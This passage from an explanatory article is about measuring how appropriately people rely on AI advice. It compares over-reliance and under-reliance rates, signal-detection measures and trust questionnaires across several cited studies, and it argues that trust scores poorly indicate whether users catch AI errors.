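Nadia's relative self-reliance is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%. Someone who always switches to the AI's answer has a relative AI reliance of 100% and a relative self-reliance of 0%, and someone who never switches has the reverse. Perfectly appropriate reliance would mean scoring 100% on both measures.

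Published rates can't always be compared directly because researchers use different denominators. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams in a question-answering game, found that wrong advice misled teams in 1.7% of the cases where they started with the right answer. That denominator apparently includes cases where the AI was also right, so the figure isn't comparable with the 25% of cases in which Nadia gave up a right answer to a mistaken AI.

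### Two users who accept the same number of answers

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions for each of two users and gets 80 right. Each question has two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one.

| | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 5 | 15 |
| All answers accepted | 75 | 75 |
| Under-reliance rate | 12.5% | 25% |
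| Over-reliance rate | 25% | 75% |
| Final answers that are right | 85 | 65 |

User A gets more answers right than the AI's 80, and user B gets fewer. User B accepts 75% of the AI's right answers and 75% of its wrong ones, so B's choices don't depend on whether the AI is right.

Even if a trust score predicted the number of accepted answers perfectly, which no questionnaire comes close to doing, users A and B would have the same score. A user who accepts 75 answers could have an over-reliance rate anywhere from 0% (75 right answers accepted and no wrong ones) to 100% (55 right answers and all 20 wrong ones).

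Very high and very low totals are more informative. Anyone who accepts 98 of the 100 answers must have accepted at least 18 of the 20 wrong ones, which is an over-reliance rate of at least 90%. Anyone who accepts only 10 must have rejected at least 70 of the 80 right ones.

A high over-reliance rate doesn't always mean poor judgment, though. If user B accepted every answer, B's over-reliance rate would rise to 100%, but B would get 80 questions right instead of 65. Someone who can't tell this AI's right answers from its wrong ones gets the best score by accepting them all.

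### Willingness to accept advice and the ability to judge it

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people distinguish real signals from noise, separates the two abilities that the example mixes: being willing to accept advice and knowing which advice to accept. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI. They call the share of right advice that people follow the hit rate (H), and the share of wrong advice that they follow the false alarm rate (F). The standard formulas are:

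d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The result d′ measures how well someone tells right advice from wrong, and is zero if they follow both equally often. The result c measures their general reluctance to accept advice, and is negative for people who tend to accept it.

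User A has a d′ of about 1.8, and user B has a d′ of zero. They accept the same number of answers, but their values of c also differ (−0.24 and −0.67) because c weights right and wrong advice equally, while the AI is right four times as often as it is wrong.

The method is older than today's AI assistants. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a version for alarms. It measures compliance and reliance by how far an alarm, or its silence, shifts the amount of evidence people need before they decide something is wrong. It separately measures how well the person and the alarm detect problems together.

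A general trust score should be related mainly to c. Agreeing with "I trust the system" is a poor indicator of whether someone can spot its mistakes, which depends more on what they know, how carefully they check, and what the screen shows them. Even knowing the subject may not be enough. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, teams that were better at answering questions were not better at using the AI. People also tended to rely on superficial features of its explanations, such as quotations, although signs that it had understood the question were a better guide.

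Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. These averages imply that people were both reluctant to take advice (c of about 0.63) and poor at judging it (d′ of about 0.43).

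### When more willingness helps

If a company could make its users more willing to accept advice without improving their judgment, would their decisions get better? Berger and colleagues give a formula that answers this. Here, p is the person's accuracy without help and q is the AI's accuracy:

final accuracy = p × q + p × (1 − q) × (1 − F) + (1 − p) × q × H

The formula's three terms cover cases where the person and the AI are both right, where the person correctly rejects the AI's answer, and where the person correctly switches to it. The formula assumes that the person's errors are unrelated to the AI's and that people keep their answer when the AI agrees with it.

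The table applies the formula to someone who is right 70% of the time without help. The first row uses the averages from the ten datasets. The other rows keep d′ at 0.43 and change only the person's willingness.

| Willingness to accept advice | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Final accuracy, AI 80% accurate | Final accuracy, AI 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 34% | 20% | 75% | 71% |
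| Medium | 58% | 42% | 78% | 69% |
| High | 80% | 66% | 80% | 66% |

Greater willingness raises accuracy by about 5 percentage points with the better AI and lowers it by about the same amount with the worse one. A rise in trust scores alone therefore doesn't show whether accuracy has improved or declined.

In one of the ten datasets, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 51% of the time without help, while the AI was right 87% of the time. Berger and colleagues point out that these people would have done better simply by taking more of the AI's advice.

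### Trust beside rates of right and wrong acceptance

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) collected the data needed to test this argument. In each of 120 simulated missions, 193 people chose between two uninhabited vehicles. An aid recommended one of the vehicles, and it was right 65% of the time for some people and 90% for others. Participants learned after each mission whether the aid had been right, and answered six questions about trust at the end.

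The researchers calculated how often each participant rejected a wrong recommendation. They also calculated a hit rate, but defined it more strictly than Berger and colleagues do. To score a hit, a participant had to accept a right recommendation and correctly judge whether the information behind it was accurate.

Gegoff and colleagues list the moderate and strong correlations among their measures. Trust appears only once, in a strong correlation with how usable people found the aid. Its correlations with hits and correct rejections were therefore presumably below about 0.30, the researchers' benchmark for a moderate correlation. If so, trust explained less than about 9% of the variance in either.

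The more reliable aid raised both average trust (from 2.30 to 3.14 out of 5) and the average hit rate (from 88% to 93%), so part of any link between trust and hits would come from differences between the groups.

Hits and correct rejections had a moderate positive correlation. If people had differed mainly in their willingness to accept advice, those who accepted more right advice would also have accepted more wrong advice, and the correlation would have been negative. The positive correlation suggests that they differed more in their ability to judge the advice. However, the strict definition of a hit probably strengthened the correlation, because it favors people with good judgment.

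Trust can also rise for good reason while people get worse at catching errors. Among participants who saw the most detail about the aid's reasoning, those with the more reliable aid trusted it much more, but they also over-relied on it more, failing to reject 35% of its wrong recommendations, compared with 24% for those with the less reliable aid.

People could still accept fewer errors from the more accurate aid. Suppose one aid makes 35 wrong recommendations in 100 and another makes 10. At those over-reliance rates, people would accept about 8 errors from the first aid and 3 or 4 from the second.

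### When trust predicts over-reliance

Some researchers treat high trust as a warning sign of over-reliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites two studies, by Klingbeil and colleagues and by He and colleagues, to support the view that trust predicts reliance and therefore over-reliance. This view fits the signal-detection argument, as does Srinivasan and Thomason's finding that people with higher trust accepted wrong advice more often and rejected correct advice less often.

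In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos report a less balanced result. They analyzed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and with what, to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions that were right 75% of the time. After each set of questions, participants rated the statement "I trust this AI's suggestions for optimal replacement" from 1 to 5.

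People with higher trust were more likely to accept the AI's choice of ingredient when it was wrong, but not detectably more likely to accept it when it was right. However, trust was not significantly correlated with accepting the complete suggestion, right or wrong. Each set of questions also included only three wrong suggestions. And people could agree with a right suggestion because they already knew the answer, which would hide a link between trust and accepting good advice.

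The same experiment tested ways of making people think before accepting a suggestion, such as having them wait for it. These methods reduced over-reliance in choosing an ingredient to 48%, from 64% when people were simply shown the AI's suggestion and explanation. Average trust was 3.72 with these methods and 3.91 without them, a difference that was not statistically significant. A company tracking only trust could easily have missed the improvement.

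### Over-reliance that depends on effort and reward

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) measured both trust and over-reliance but did not report how the two were related. They were studying how effort and reward affect over-reliance, and they tried to keep trust from influencing the results. For example, they did not tell people how accurate the AI was or give them feedback during the main task.

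Across five experiments, 731 people tried to find which of a maze's four exits was the right one. A simulated AI suggested an exit, and its accuracy was usually about 80%. In the hardest mazes, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the AI also highlighted its route, because they could see where the route went through a wall. In one version, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion.

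In another experiment, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when more money was at stake. A single trust score per person can't explain this difference.

Later researchers have used more precise measures of appropriate reliance, though many don't compare them with trust. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies published since 2018. The table shows how many used each measure.

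| Measure | Studies, out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Trust in Automation questionnaire | 5 |
| Other ratings of perceived trust | 4 |

At most nine of the studies therefore used either kind of trust rating. The counts don't show how common these measures are in research on AI advice generally, because Raees and Papangelis included only studies with behavioral measures of appropriate reliance. They conclude that trust ratings don't show whether reliance is appropriate, but they don't combine correlations across studies to test this. The distinction between willingness and judgment supports their conclusion better than the counts do.

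### Comparing trust with the system's accuracy

A trust score might be more useful when compared with a record of how well the system performs. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers often define appropriate trust as a match between how well people think a system performs and how well it actually performs. By that definition, users who report very high trust in a mediocre system could be at risk of over-relying on it.

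*Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Calibration Ratio" to measure how closely trust, reliance and a system's capability match. The Tufts University researchers planned to test the idea with about 100 people playing a game in which they sort puzzle pieces on a conveyor belt. Players can hand any share of the work to a robot called Otto, which sorts 20%, 50% or 80% of its pieces in time. Every 20 pieces, the game pauses and players report how much they trust Otto and their own ability. The paper describes the design but reports no results.

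Any such ratio depends on how the trust rating is converted to a percentage. Suppose someone rates their trust at 5 on a 7-point scale and the AI is right 69% of the time. Dividing 5 by 7 gives 71%, which suggests slightly too much trust. But the scale starts at 1, so a 5 is also four of the six steps from bottom to top, or 67%, which suggests slightly too little. The rating doesn't show which conversion is right, or whether the person was thinking about accuracy at all.

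Reliance and accuracy can both be percentages, but they shouldn't necessarily match. If an AI is right on 80 of 100 two-choice questions and someone accepts 80 of its answers at random, the ratio of reliance to accuracy is 1. On average, that person gets 68 questions right, compared with 80 for someone who accepts all 100 answers.

Researchers can avoid the problem of units by asking people how often they think the AI is right. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked this with a slider from 0% to 100%. If users guess 95% and the AI is right 80% of the time in tests, they overestimate it by 15 percentage points. The answer has a clear meaning, though it measures only one part of trust.

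But an accurate estimate doesn't ensure good decisions. User B could know that the AI is right 80% of the time and still accept its right and wrong answers at the same rate. In a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke, which Mehrotra and colleagues describe, information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. Wang and colleagues found a stronger effect in 2008. People who knew the reliability of a combat identification aid trusted it more and relied on it more.

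Asking people how likely each AI answer is to be right could come closer to measuring their judgment. Researchers could check these estimates the way meteorologists check rain forecasts, by collecting all the answers that people thought were 70% likely to be right and counting how many were. Higher estimates for right answers than for wrong ones would show that people have some ability to tell them apart.

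*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviewed six studies, none of which had used a formal analysis of this kind. It also describes Klingbeil and colleagues' finding that after the AI made errors, people's reliance on it fell less than their trust ratings did. Similarly, Jones and colleagues found that students followed an advisor they rated poorly. A drop in trust is therefore weak evidence that people have become careful enough.

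### Defensible uses of a trust score

Trust scores are an easy way to learn how people experience a system. A low score can prompt a company to ask what is wrong, even if employees keep using the system because they have to. People can also give ratings for tasks such as drafting a letter, where an over-reliance rate is hard to define because there may be no single right answer. The ratings can't replace that rate, but they can reveal complaints that wouldn't show up in a usage log.

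Trust scores are also a reasonable guide to where to look first for over-reliance, especially if the questionnaire asks people to estimate the system's accuracy. Suppose nurses on one ward think a triage tool is right 95% of the time, nurses on another put it at 80%, and an audit finds that it is right 80% of the time on both wards. The first ward is a sensible place to start, although its nurses may still check the tool's work carefully.

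High trust isn't sound evidence that people are overseeing an AI well, nor is low trust sound evidence that they will catch its mistakes. A company also shouldn't make higher trust a goal in itself, because it could reach that goal by making people more willing to accept wrong advice.

The hospital could test whether nurses catch errors by giving them practice cases that include known mistakes by the tool. With ten mistakes per nurse, each nurse's over-reliance rate would be uncertain by up to about 30 percentage points either way. For a group of 30 nurses, the uncertainty would be about 6 points, or somewhat more if nurses differ widely. The test would therefore work much better for comparing wards than for judging one nurse. It should also include cases where the tool is right, because otherwise a nurse who rejected everything would get a perfect result.
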